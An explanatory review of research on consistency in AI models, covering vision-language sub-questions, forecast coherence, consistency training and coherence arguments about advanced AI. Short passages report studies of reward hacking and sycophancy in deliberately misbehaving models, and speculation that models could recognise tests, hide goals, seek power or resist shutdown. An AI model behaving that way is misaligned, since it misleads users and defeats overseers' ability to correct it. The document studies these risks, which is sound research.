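The association was also much weaker when one of the tests was excluded. In that test, a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then endorses it. The clinical mistakes also often involve incomplete reasoning, such as triage advice that doesn't say when a patient needs urgent care. The association may therefore partly reflect a tendency to accept incomplete reasoning, rather than consistency in general.

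### When a related question adds information

A second check is useful only if it catches wrong answers that got through the first. In the imaginary example, 720 right and 100 wrong answers passed the first check. If a second check passes 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the chance that an answer is right rises from 88% to 93% for answers that pass both. If the second check passes everything the first did, the chance stays at 88%. Asking the model an eleventh time often doesn't help for the same reason, because the model can repeat its mistake, as the coding agent did when it misread one task the same way in all five runs.

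Asking a related question can reveal an error that repeating the original question would miss, if the original mistake doesn't determine the answer to the related question. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia might still answer "Canberra" when asked where the country's parliament meets, which would expose a contradiction. If it answers "Sydney" again, the two answers agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

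Even a small change to the question can help show why answers agree. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Some of the earlier agreement must have depended on the options' positions rather than their content.

The model also has to be able to answer the related question. If the question is so obscure that 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones pass the consistency check, a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 83%. Asking the questions in separate conversations helps too, because an earlier mistake can spread to later answers. When Kassner and colleagues' system showed Macaw its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog, so the two answers agreed but were both wrong.

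## Do vision-language models that get the main question right also get its parts right?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can get a question right and then fail a simpler question about the same picture. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo of yellow bananas. A model correctly answers "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", but answers "green" when asked whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. Because it got the colour wrong, the model probably got the ripeness question right for the wrong reason. The colour question is an entailed sub-question, a simpler question whose answer follows from, or is needed for, the answer to the main one.

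There are four possible outcomes:

| Main question | Sub-question | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The answers fit good reasoning, though the model may not have judged ripeness by colour |
| Right | Wrong | The model guessed or took a shortcut, such as answering yes to most yes-or-no questions |
| Wrong | Right | The model saw the colour but drew the wrong conclusion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Misreading the picture may explain the wrong main answer |

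These interpretations aren't certain. A model might get the colour wrong but judge ripeness correctly from black spots on the skin. Each main question also has about three sub-questions, so a model that gets one sub-question right may still have missed something else it needed.

Selvaraju and colleagues had crowd workers write about 238,000 sub-questions for 77,000 main questions. To check that the sub-questions covered enough, they had other workers answer the main questions using the sub-questions and their answers, but not the picture. Most workers got the right answer for 89% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they saw neither the picture nor the sub-questions.

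A model's consistency score is the share of its correctly answered main questions for which it also gets the sub-question right. Pythia, a leading model from 2018, scored 71.7%. Training it to look at the same part of the picture for both questions raised the score to 76.8%. *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) instead trained Pythia to rely on similar internal features for a main question and its sub-questions, and on different ones for unrelated questions about the picture. This raised its consistency score from 71.8% to 78.4% but lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

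### Why the score can rise without a stronger link

If a model's answers to main questions and sub-questions were independent, this score would equal its accuracy on sub-questions. For example, a model that gets 90% of sub-questions right and guesses at random on every main question would score about 90%.

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of questions:

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
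| --- | --- | --- |
| Main question right | 60 | 20 |
| Main question wrong | 12 | 8 |

The model gets 60 of 80 sub-questions right when its main answer is right, a score of 75%, and 12 of 20 when its main answer is wrong, or 60%. The 15-point gap is evidence that the answers are linked, since it would be zero if they were independent. Like kappa, the gap corrects for agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It doesn't prove that the model used one answer to reach the other, because a clear photo makes both questions easier.

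The published results from 2020 are detailed enough to calculate this gap:

| Model | Sub-question right when main answer is right | Sub-question right when main answer is wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, Selvaraju and colleagues | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| After their training | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Pythia, Dharur and colleagues | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| After their training | 78% | 67% | 11 points |

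Both kinds of training made Pythia better at sub-questions in general, with a larger improvement where the main answer was wrong. The link between main answers and sub-answers weakened slightly, if it changed at all. Pairs with a wrong main answer and a right sub-answer, which Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to make rarer, rose from 17.4% to 19.3% of all pairs. On a balanced set of sub-questions, where a model gains less by favouring common answers, the score rose only from 75.7% to 75.8%.

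### Right answers without the right parts

Newer models still get some answers right after misreading the picture. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 150 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests and read through its reasoning. The model solved 41% of the puzzles. Of these correct answers, 29% came with reasoning that contained a mistake about what was in the picture, and only 55% came with reasoning free of any mistake. These results come from one 2024 model, and the 29% is only about 18 answers.

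*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of four newer models. The researchers tested each model on every question in three separate ways. If a question asked for the sum of two values in a chart, for example, the model had to read the two values from the chart, work out the answer from the correct values without the chart, and answer the original question directly. They did the same with computer-generated scenes, in which the model had to count two groups of objects.

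Their published rates allow the same comparison as for Pythia, with reading and solving as the two parts:

| Model and pictures | Direct accuracy | Both parts right when direct answer is right | Both parts right when direct answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, charts | 64% | 90% | 40% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, charts | 62% | 87% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5 8B, charts | 67% | 94% | 76% |
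| Molmo2-O 7B, charts | 58% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scenes | 38% | 65% | 46% |
| Molmo2-O 7B, scenes | 32% | 27% | 18% |

On charts, a model that gets the main question right usually gets both parts right too. On scenes, Molmo failed at least one part, almost always the counting, in nearly three-quarters of the questions it got right. Some of these right answers may not be luck, because a model that counts seven cubes as eight can still correctly answer that there are more cubes than spheres.

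The gap between the last two columns ranges from about 9 to about 50 points, so the link between getting the main question right and getting its parts right is much stronger for some models than for others, even at similar accuracy.

### Right parts, wrong answer

The last column of that table shows that InternVL got both parts right on 76% of the questions it answered wrongly. That share is the highest in the table partly because InternVL read 90% of the charts correctly and solved 98% of the questions when given the correct values, so few of its wrong answers could come from failing at either part.

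Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found an extreme case. They showed models a grid of cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items, and asked them to choose a set of items that stayed within budget and obeyed several other rules. Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but made a valid choice on only 19.75% of the eight-card grids. Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time, since only one of the 56 possible three-card choices is valid.

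This model would be perfectly consistent by Selvaraju and colleagues' score, because it gets every sub-question right. The score doesn't reflect its failures on the main questions because it leaves out cases where the main answer is wrong. Finding these failures requires measuring how often the main answer is right when the sub-answers are right.

Several controls rule out simple explanations for the failures. Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered every question about individual items correctly on 362 of 400 full eight-card grids, but made a valid choice on only 5.8% of those. The 7B version found the right items 97.5% of the time when given descriptions of them, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out which ones to choose. The 3B model's success rate fell from 99.75% with two cards to 5.75% with eight, but this comparison is less informative because the two-card task asked for two cards, so the only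 possible choice was to take both.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested a model trained on pictures of blocks. The model counted the blocks of each colour, but its answer to a related question about the picture often disagreed with those counts. When it was given its counts as text, and they were correct, it answered the related question almost perfectly.

More capable models also fail to use what they have just described. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars of different colours. The models named a single colour at least 95.8% of the time when they weren't asked to list the cars first, although the paper's abstract attributes rates this high to models that had correctly listed them. When the models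 were asked for a list, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to between 49% and 85% for the others. Some of the remaining single-colour answers may be reasonable, since people also assume that "the car" means the most prominent one.

Having the model write down the parts before answering often corrects the final answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained models to state the chart values or counts first, which fixed at least 92.5% of the errors where both parts had been right. But extra steps can also introduce mistakes. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to generate its own sub-questions. Out of 500 questions, the trained model corrected 69 of the original model's wrong answers but got 42 wrong that the original had answered correctly. The new errors were mostly on simple questions, such as the colour of an object.

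### The same content in different forms

A model should also give the same answer when only the form of a question changes. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConBench, which tests a model on the same fact in a picture with a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a short-answer question. The model also has to caption the picture. One model captioned a picture as a man in a dinosaur costume, then answered that the dinosaur was not played by a human.

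On the simplest visual questions, GPT-4o was right 89.2% of the time on true-or-false questions, 79.4% on multiple choice and 61.7% on written answers. ConBench gives a point only if all three answers are right, so its score can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest form. A model with the same knowledge as GPT-4o but worse at guessing would score only slightly lower. The same wrong answer appeared in both the multiple-choice and written versions at most 0.5% of the time.

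Vision models can still often be consistent and wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked opposite yes-or-no questions about classic visual illusions. GPT-5's answers were consistent on 92% of the pairs, but both were right on only 61%, so it was consistently wrong on 31%. Two wrong answers to opposite yes-or-no questions are always consistent with each other, which isn't true of wrong written answers.

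Van Sprang and colleagues tested models with text, images and mixtures of the two, and included several model families at two sizes. The results again leave out any question whose text a model misread.

| Smaller and larger model | Same answer in all three forms | Solved in some forms but not all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3, 2B and 14B | 33% → 78% | 64% → 20% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 54% → 76% | 42% → 21% |
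| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | 65% → 85% | 32% → 14% |

The last column is a share of the questions that the model solved in at least one form. Larger models are more consistent here, but much of this again follows from their higher accuracy. On a set of newly written equations, GPT-5-mini solved 98.7% when they were given as text, 97.3% as pictures and 95.3% as a mixture. If its errors were independent, it would get all three forms right 91.5% of the time. Its answers matched 91.9% of the time, so its accuracy alone can explain its consistency, though it made too few mistakes to tell whether they were linked. Qwen2.5-VL 32B's answers matched 69% of the time, compared with the 58% expected from independent errors, so its mistakes did tend to fall on the same questions.

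*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tests sound. A question might play a dog's bark and ask for the matching picture, or show the picture and ask for the matching words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was lowest, at 59%, when the question was a sound and the options were pictures, and highest, at 89%, when the question was a picture and the options were text. Human accuracy ranged only from 86% to 96%.

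The benchmark measures unevenness by the standard deviation of accuracy across the six combinations of text, pictures and sound. PandaGPT's standard deviation was only 0.5 points, compared with 11.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but PandaGPT was probably guessing, since it got about 25% of four-option questions right. In the Unified-IO 2 family, accuracy rose with model size from 28% to 33%, and the standard deviation from 3.7 to 6.3 points. Like other comparisons of average accuracy, the measure can also miss changes in individual answers.

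### Do larger models close the gap?

Larger models have a smaller gap between their performance on the parts and on the whole, but the gap doesn't disappear. On the eight-card grids, Qwen2.5-VL made a valid choice 5.75% of the time with 3 billion weights, 12.25% with 7 billion and 18.5% with 32 billion. On *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can resolve conflicts between pictures and text, the same family averaged 58.7% with 7 billion weights, 68.3% with 32 billion and 69.3% with 72 billion. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 vision-language models on varied prompts and found that larger models did better within a family, but that a model's family mattered more than its size. For example, the 2-billion-weight InternVL2 did about as well as the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5.

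Text-only models show the same gap, and researchers have tested much larger ones. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked at tasks where a model could do every step separately. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to combine the steps in 72% of these cases, and the 405-billion version failed in 39%, no better than the 70-billion version. Reasoning models failed less often, with the rate falling from 41% to 31% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and from 49% to 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Reasoning may help more than further increases in size, which would fit the gains from making vision models write down the parts first.

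### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

Misreading the picture and faulty reasoning both cause errors, and which causes more depends on the picture. Molmo's main difficulty was counting objects in scenes, while InternVL could usually read a chart and solve the question separately but often failed to do both at once. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) traced 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's errors on visual maths problems to misreading the picture.

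Replacing the picture with text on the card task raised Gemma 3 27B's success rate from 19.75% to 33.5%, so it still failed on two-thirds of the grids when it had no picture to read. Models also seem to have difficulty combining information from different forms. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), models did worse when three necessary facts came in three different forms than when all three came in any one form, even the one they handled worst.

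In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) separated seeing from reasoning by having text-only models question a vision model about a picture. In one example, the vision model usually answers that a woman is behind a man, but also describes the two as walking arm in arm. A careful reasoner would notice the conflict and conclude that they are side by side.

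The researchers chose 1,000 questions that the vision model answered correctly only one to five times in eleven attempts. The text-only models' accuracy on these questions rose with what the researchers call the vision model's consistency. But this "consistency" is how many of the eleven answers were correct, so the result shows that models reason better from better information. It is not evidence that consistent answers are more accurate.

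Comparing the text-only models is more useful because the vision model stays the same. With one vision model, increasing Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion weights raised accuracy from 38% to 44% on everyday photos and from 35% to 43% on charts. People who also couldn't see the pictures scored 72% on photos and 86% on charts, though the test included only questions that at least one person could solve.

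People also asked different questions from the 7-billion-weight model. They began by asking for a general description of the picture 97% of the time, compared with 38% for the model. In later rounds, 23% of the model's questions and 13% of people's asked the vision model to confirm an answer, as in "So the answer is B?" Such questions are little better than asking the same thing again.

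## Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Making a model more consistent can make it more accurate, but most of the benefit comes from other effects of the methods used. Forcing a model's answers to be consistent with one another improves accuracy slightly at best. Averaging out random errors or training the model on real outcomes helps much more, and can work just as well when consistency isn't a goal.

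Correlations across models can't show whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate, because general capability may raise both. Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91, but they compared different models, not one model before and after a change. The same problem arises with people. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked poker novices, occasional players and experts to judge poker probabilities. More coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate, but experience could easily have improved both. Teaching a novice that the chances of winning and not winning must add up to 100% wouldn't teach them the odds of drawing a flush.

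Zhu and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people estimate probabilities from samples. A simplified version shows how one cause can improve both coherence and accuracy. Suppose a forecaster imagines five random scenarios and reports the share in which an event happens, then imagines five new ones and reports the share in which it doesn't. If the true chance is 50%, these are the average results:

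| Method | Squared error of each estimate | Squared gap between the total and 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five scenarios per question | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Twenty scenarios per question | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Five, but the second answer is 100% minus the first | 0.05 | 0 |
| Five, combining both answers into one estimate | 0.025 | 0 |

Forecasters who imagine more scenarios are both more coherent and more accurate. But if a forecaster gives two answers and derives the second from the first, the answers become fully coherent without becoming more accurate. Combining the two answers also makes them coherent, and it halves the error because the estimate then uses the scenarios behind both answers, ten in all.

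### A small guaranteed gain

There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from coherence. Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the same for a broad class of scores that, like the Brier score, reward forecasters for stating what they believe.

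Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 60% too. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%. If the event happens, the squared errors change as follows:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The total also falls from 0.52 to 0.50 if the event doesn't happen. But the error on one of the two questions always rises, so only the total error is guaranteed to fall.

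The proof is easiest to see by plotting the two probabilities as a point on a graph. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every coherent forecast lies on the line between them. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecast closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total squared error falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

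The gain can be larger with other rules of probability. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives one event a 95% chance but gives a broader event that includes it only 55%. Changing both to 75%, the nearest coherent forecast, lowers the total squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

Correcting small inconsistencies improves accuracy very little, because the guaranteed improvement depends on the square of the distance between the original and corrected probabilities. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, correcting them lowers the total squared error by only 0.005. For comparison, answering 50% to both questions gives a total squared error of 0.5.

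The theorem compares an incoherent forecast only with a particular correction of it, so it doesn't imply that coherent forecasters are generally more accurate.

Forecasters may use scores that the guarantee doesn't cover. *Improving probabilistic infectious disease forecasting through coherence* adjusted flu forecasts for different regions to make them consistent with each other. Average performance improved, although the guarantee didn't directly apply because the US health agency's score for these forecasts doesn't measure squared error. The adjustment also used population size as a rough guide to how variable each region's forecast was. Such information about reliability can help a great deal, and coherence alone doesn't provide it.

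### Correcting a model's forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tried to turn this idea into a better forecaster. Their ArbitrageForecaster works in three steps:

1. It takes a question and generates related ones, such as a paraphrase or the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model, GPT-4o-mini, for a probability on each.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest sure profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

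For example, if the model gives a question 50% and its paraphrase 60%, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 55%. Its answers can still be inconsistent, because when it is asked the paraphrase directly, it generates a further paraphrase. If the model gives that one 70%, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the method to its own output, up to four times.

ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on the checks used to build it. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the rule that the chance of A must be an average of its chances with and without B. Correcting for negation and paraphrases together improved consistency on both. But the forecaster did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

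The lack of a clear gain in accuracy isn't surprising, because the guaranteed gain is small. Arbitrage profit is the guaranteed improvement from correcting an inconsistent forecast, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation, it is about 0.01. Answering 50% to both gives a total error of 1.39 on the same scale, so an experiment would need a great many questions to detect a gain this small.

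Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1 search for news and forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related questions for each, and GPT-5.1 forecast those separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read each group of forecasts along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and give a new probability for each question. The training gave about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

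The table compares this model and several alternatives with GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements. The last column covers probabilities that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained on ten forecasts of the same question, not related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
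| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, instructed to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, shown the forecasts and reasoning | −5.8% | −18% |

GPT-5.1 made the forecasts perfectly coherent when instructed to, but they became less accurate. Giving it the reasoning behind the forecasts instead made them more accurate but only slightly more coherent.

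The penalty for inconsistency made the model more consistent but no more accurate. The Brier score was about the same with and without the penalty, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Related questions weren't necessary for accuracy either, since ten forecasts of the same question worked almost as well as forecasts of related questions.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the forecaster's reasoning is the key to improving both consistency and accuracy. Their results support this for accuracy, since most of the gain disappeared without the reasoning. However, the trained model was not reliably more accurate than a simple average of ten forecasts. Its clearer advantage was a large gain in consistency with no loss of accuracy.

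Yuan and colleagues give an example of a simple correction going wrong. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right, although the total error still falls.

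Something similar could have happened with their real forecasts. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the negated questions than on the originals, with Brier scores of 0.176 and 0.152. By the published figures, replacing each forecast in both sets with the average of itself and 100% minus the forecast for the opposite question would lower the combined average score from 0.164 to 0.152. But the score on the original questions would get slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1524. All of the improvement would be on the negated questions, which the researchers added to test consistency.

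### Can consistency help models judge philosophy?

Consistency would be especially useful as a training target in subjects where people can't agree on the right answers. Caspar Oesterheld reported a preliminary test of this idea in a 2026 blog post, while preparing a fuller paper. Models rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments on a scale from 0 to 1. Oesterheld measured their accuracy by how often they ranked critiques in the wrong order compared with the ratings in the dataset. To measure consistency, Oesterheld used 398 slightly reworded critiques and asked for 20 to 40 ratings of each version. The score is

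inconsistency = average of (mean rating of original − mean rating of rewording)² / variance of all the model's ratings.

Dividing by the variance stops a model from looking consistent just because it gives everything nearly the same rating. Suppose rewording a critique changes one model's ratings by 0.01 and another's by 0.05. The first model's squared change is 25 times smaller. But if its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second model's have a standard deviation of 0.25, the first has an inconsistency of 1 and the second has an inconsistency of 0.04. The second model's ratings depend far more on the critique than on its wording.

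Oesterheld points out that the division has a weakness, because a model could improve its score by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which increases the variance without necessarily making it harder to be consistent.

Oesterheld also corrects for random variation by subtracting an estimate of the squared difference it would produce on its own. For example, if a model's repeated ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.1, two averages of 20 ratings will have an average squared difference of 0.001 even if rewording has no effect.

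The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors, so a positive number means that more consistent judges were more accurate.

| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 models | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Models, including one outlier | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 116 prompt and temperature settings for GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 105 settings for Claude Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

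The outlier, a Qwen3 model, was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception in the other direction, as it was among the most consistent models despite its small size.

General capability could explain the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models. Oesterheld notes that scores on the ranking task closely follow general capability. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) also found that newer and higher-tier models were generally better at judging conceptual arguments, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus ahead of Sonnet.

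Comparing settings of a single model largely avoids this problem. Each setting used a random selection of expert-written instructions and examples, with a random temperature. A good set of instructions could still improve consistency and accuracy separately. Even so, if prompts that give consistent answers also tend to give accurate ones, someone who only wants to choose a prompt will do better on average by choosing a consistent one.

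A correlation of 0.24 wouldn't help much in choosing an accurate setting, though. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the most consistent of 116 settings would on average be only about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a typical one, while the most accurate would be about 2.6 standard deviations better. The real relationship may be stronger, because both measurements were noisy, which weakens the measured correlation.

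With this many settings, the Haiku 3 and GPT-5 Nano results are both compatible with a true correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, so the Haiku 3 result neither confirms nor contradicts the one for GPT-5 Nano. Oesterheld couldn't collect more data on Haiku 3 because Anthropic had retired it.

Training a model on the consistency score is riskier than using the score to choose among prompts. Oesterheld's settings were random, so none of them was chosen to raise the score. A model trained on the score may become consistent in ways that have nothing to do with judging arguments well, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy could then disappear.

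### Training models to agree with themselves

Some training methods improve reasoning by rewarding agreement. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes recent work that does this without needing the correct answers. The model answers a question several times and gets a higher reward when more of its final answers match.

Training a model to be more consistent can make it more accurate because the right answer is often more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among six wrong answers. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy on that question rises to 100%. But if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the training reduces its accuracy to zero. The training therefore helps with scattered errors and makes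 systematic errors worse. Since Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, models that reason may gain less from this training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found a similar difference between kinds of bad behaviour. The study tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. But it usually increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer, such as that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of training runs.

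Africa and Mani expected consistency training to reinforce stable faults and suppress unstable ones. They proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and reduces it if they are less likely to. However, much of the reduction in unstable faults also occurred when they trained each model on its own answers without selecting the best ones. Consistency may therefore not have been the main cause of that improvement.

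### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares answers. A model might change its answer to suit the user's opinion, for instance, even though each answer looks reasonable by itself. One version of their proposal is to maximise

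ordinary training score + λ × average consistency score,

where the consistency score is 0 if a set of answers fits together and −1 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

They respond to several objections:

- **Someone still has to define what counts as consistent.** Pres and colleagues reply that it is easier to recognise a contradiction than to write the right answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. But recognising a contradiction doesn't show which answer to change.
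- **A model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers.** They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.
- **Consistency might make a model less capable.** They consider this an open question, but would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that could reliably explain its own behaviour.
- **Pressure to be consistent everywhere might encourage a model to represent itself as a single agent.** This could help it recognise tests and hide unwanted goals. They reply that a model that accurately describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee.

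Yuan and colleagues' results support the second reply. They trained a model for accuracy and consistency together, and it became much more consistent with no detectable loss of accuracy. But this was one forecasting task, where the model could learn from real outcomes, and philosophy has no such outcomes.

Consistency isn't always desirable, either. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position* that models should sometimes be inconsistent on moral questions if they can give a good reason.

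In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising models during training for the same kind of arbitrage profit as in the stock-market study. Coherent answers can still be badly wrong, so Andrews recommends using the penalty alongside other training signals.

### Which methods help?

The most promising approach is to train for accuracy and let consistency follow. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 forecasting questions that other models wrote from news articles. The reward depended on whether the model's answers were right and how well its stated confidence matched the outcomes. Although consistency wasn't rewarded, the model became more consistent on long-term forecasts as well as more accurate. Training on real outcomes corrects wrong answers, which also removes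 some contradictions.

When outcomes aren't available, averaging several forecasts is a good alternative, although it doesn't remove systematic errors. Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set takes little computation and is worthwhile when someone needs to use all of them together, such as a planner working with the chances of several election results. Someone who needs only one forecast may be better off leaving it unadjusted, unless there is reason to think the others are more reliable.

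## Does greater capability force a system to become coherent?

Greater capability puts some pressure on a system to become coherent, but no known theorem guarantees that it will. The pressure also differs between beliefs and preferences. A forecaster with accurate probabilities must have fairly coherent ones too, at least on easy questions. Preferences have no correct answers, so accuracy can't make them coherent in the same way. A system can also have perfectly coherent preferences without pursuing anything that people would call a goal.

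The distinction matters because a well-known argument for worrying about advanced AI depends on coherent preferences. Its conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its proponents often add that such an AI would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

### How incoherent preferences waste resources

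*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. The customer ends up with the same kind of slice and one penny less. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. Steve Omohundro, an early proponent of the argument, gave a similar example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore spends a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

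A customer who knows about all the offers in advance can avoid this loss by refusing some of them. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that a different set of offers works even against someone with foresight. With the pizza, it would go like this:

1. The customer can pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice and end the trading.
2. A customer who refuses can swap the slice for onion and end the trading.
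3. A customer who refuses again can swap it for pineapple or keep it.

At the third offer, the customer would choose pineapple over mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and the customer would choose onion. That makes the first offer a choice between onion and mushroom with a penny less. The customer prefers mushroom, so they pay a penny for a slice they already had.

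Incoherence can be wasteful even when nobody exploits it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant but refuses the machine could save more lives for less money. Apart from complications with large purchases and tight budgets, an administrator can avoid such waste only by acting as if a life had a consistent price.

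Training or competition that rewards performance should tend to remove this kind of waste. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that a machine much more intelligent than people would still look coherent to them, because they wouldn't be able to see its remaining incoherence.

### Accurate probabilities have to be fairly coherent

The Dutch book makes the same kind of argument about incoherent beliefs. There is also an argument from accuracy that doesn't involve bets. The true chances of related events are always coherent, so the nearest coherent set of probabilities can't be further away than the true chances are:

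distance from coherence ≤ distance from the true chances.

Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite 60% each, and the true chances are 70% and 30%. The nearest coherent answers, 50% and 50%, are each 10 points from the model's. The true chances, which are also coherent, are 10 and 30 points away. As a model's probabilities approach the true chances, its incoherence has to shrink.

Nobody knows the true chances for most real questions, but the outcomes also form a coherent set, with 100% for whatever happened and 0% for whatever didn't. The Brier score therefore limits incoherence too. Let p be the probability of an event that happens and q the probability given to its opposite. The errors are 1 − p and q, and the amount by which p + q misses 100% is the difference between them. The square of that difference can't exceed the sum of the squared errors, so

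average of (p + q − 1)² ≤ 2 × Brier score.

The table shows how far the total could typically be from 100% (the square root of the average squared gap).

| Brier score | Largest typical gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 71 points |
| 0.20 | 63 points |
| 0.10 | 45 points |
| 0.01 | 14 points |
| 0.001 | 4 points |

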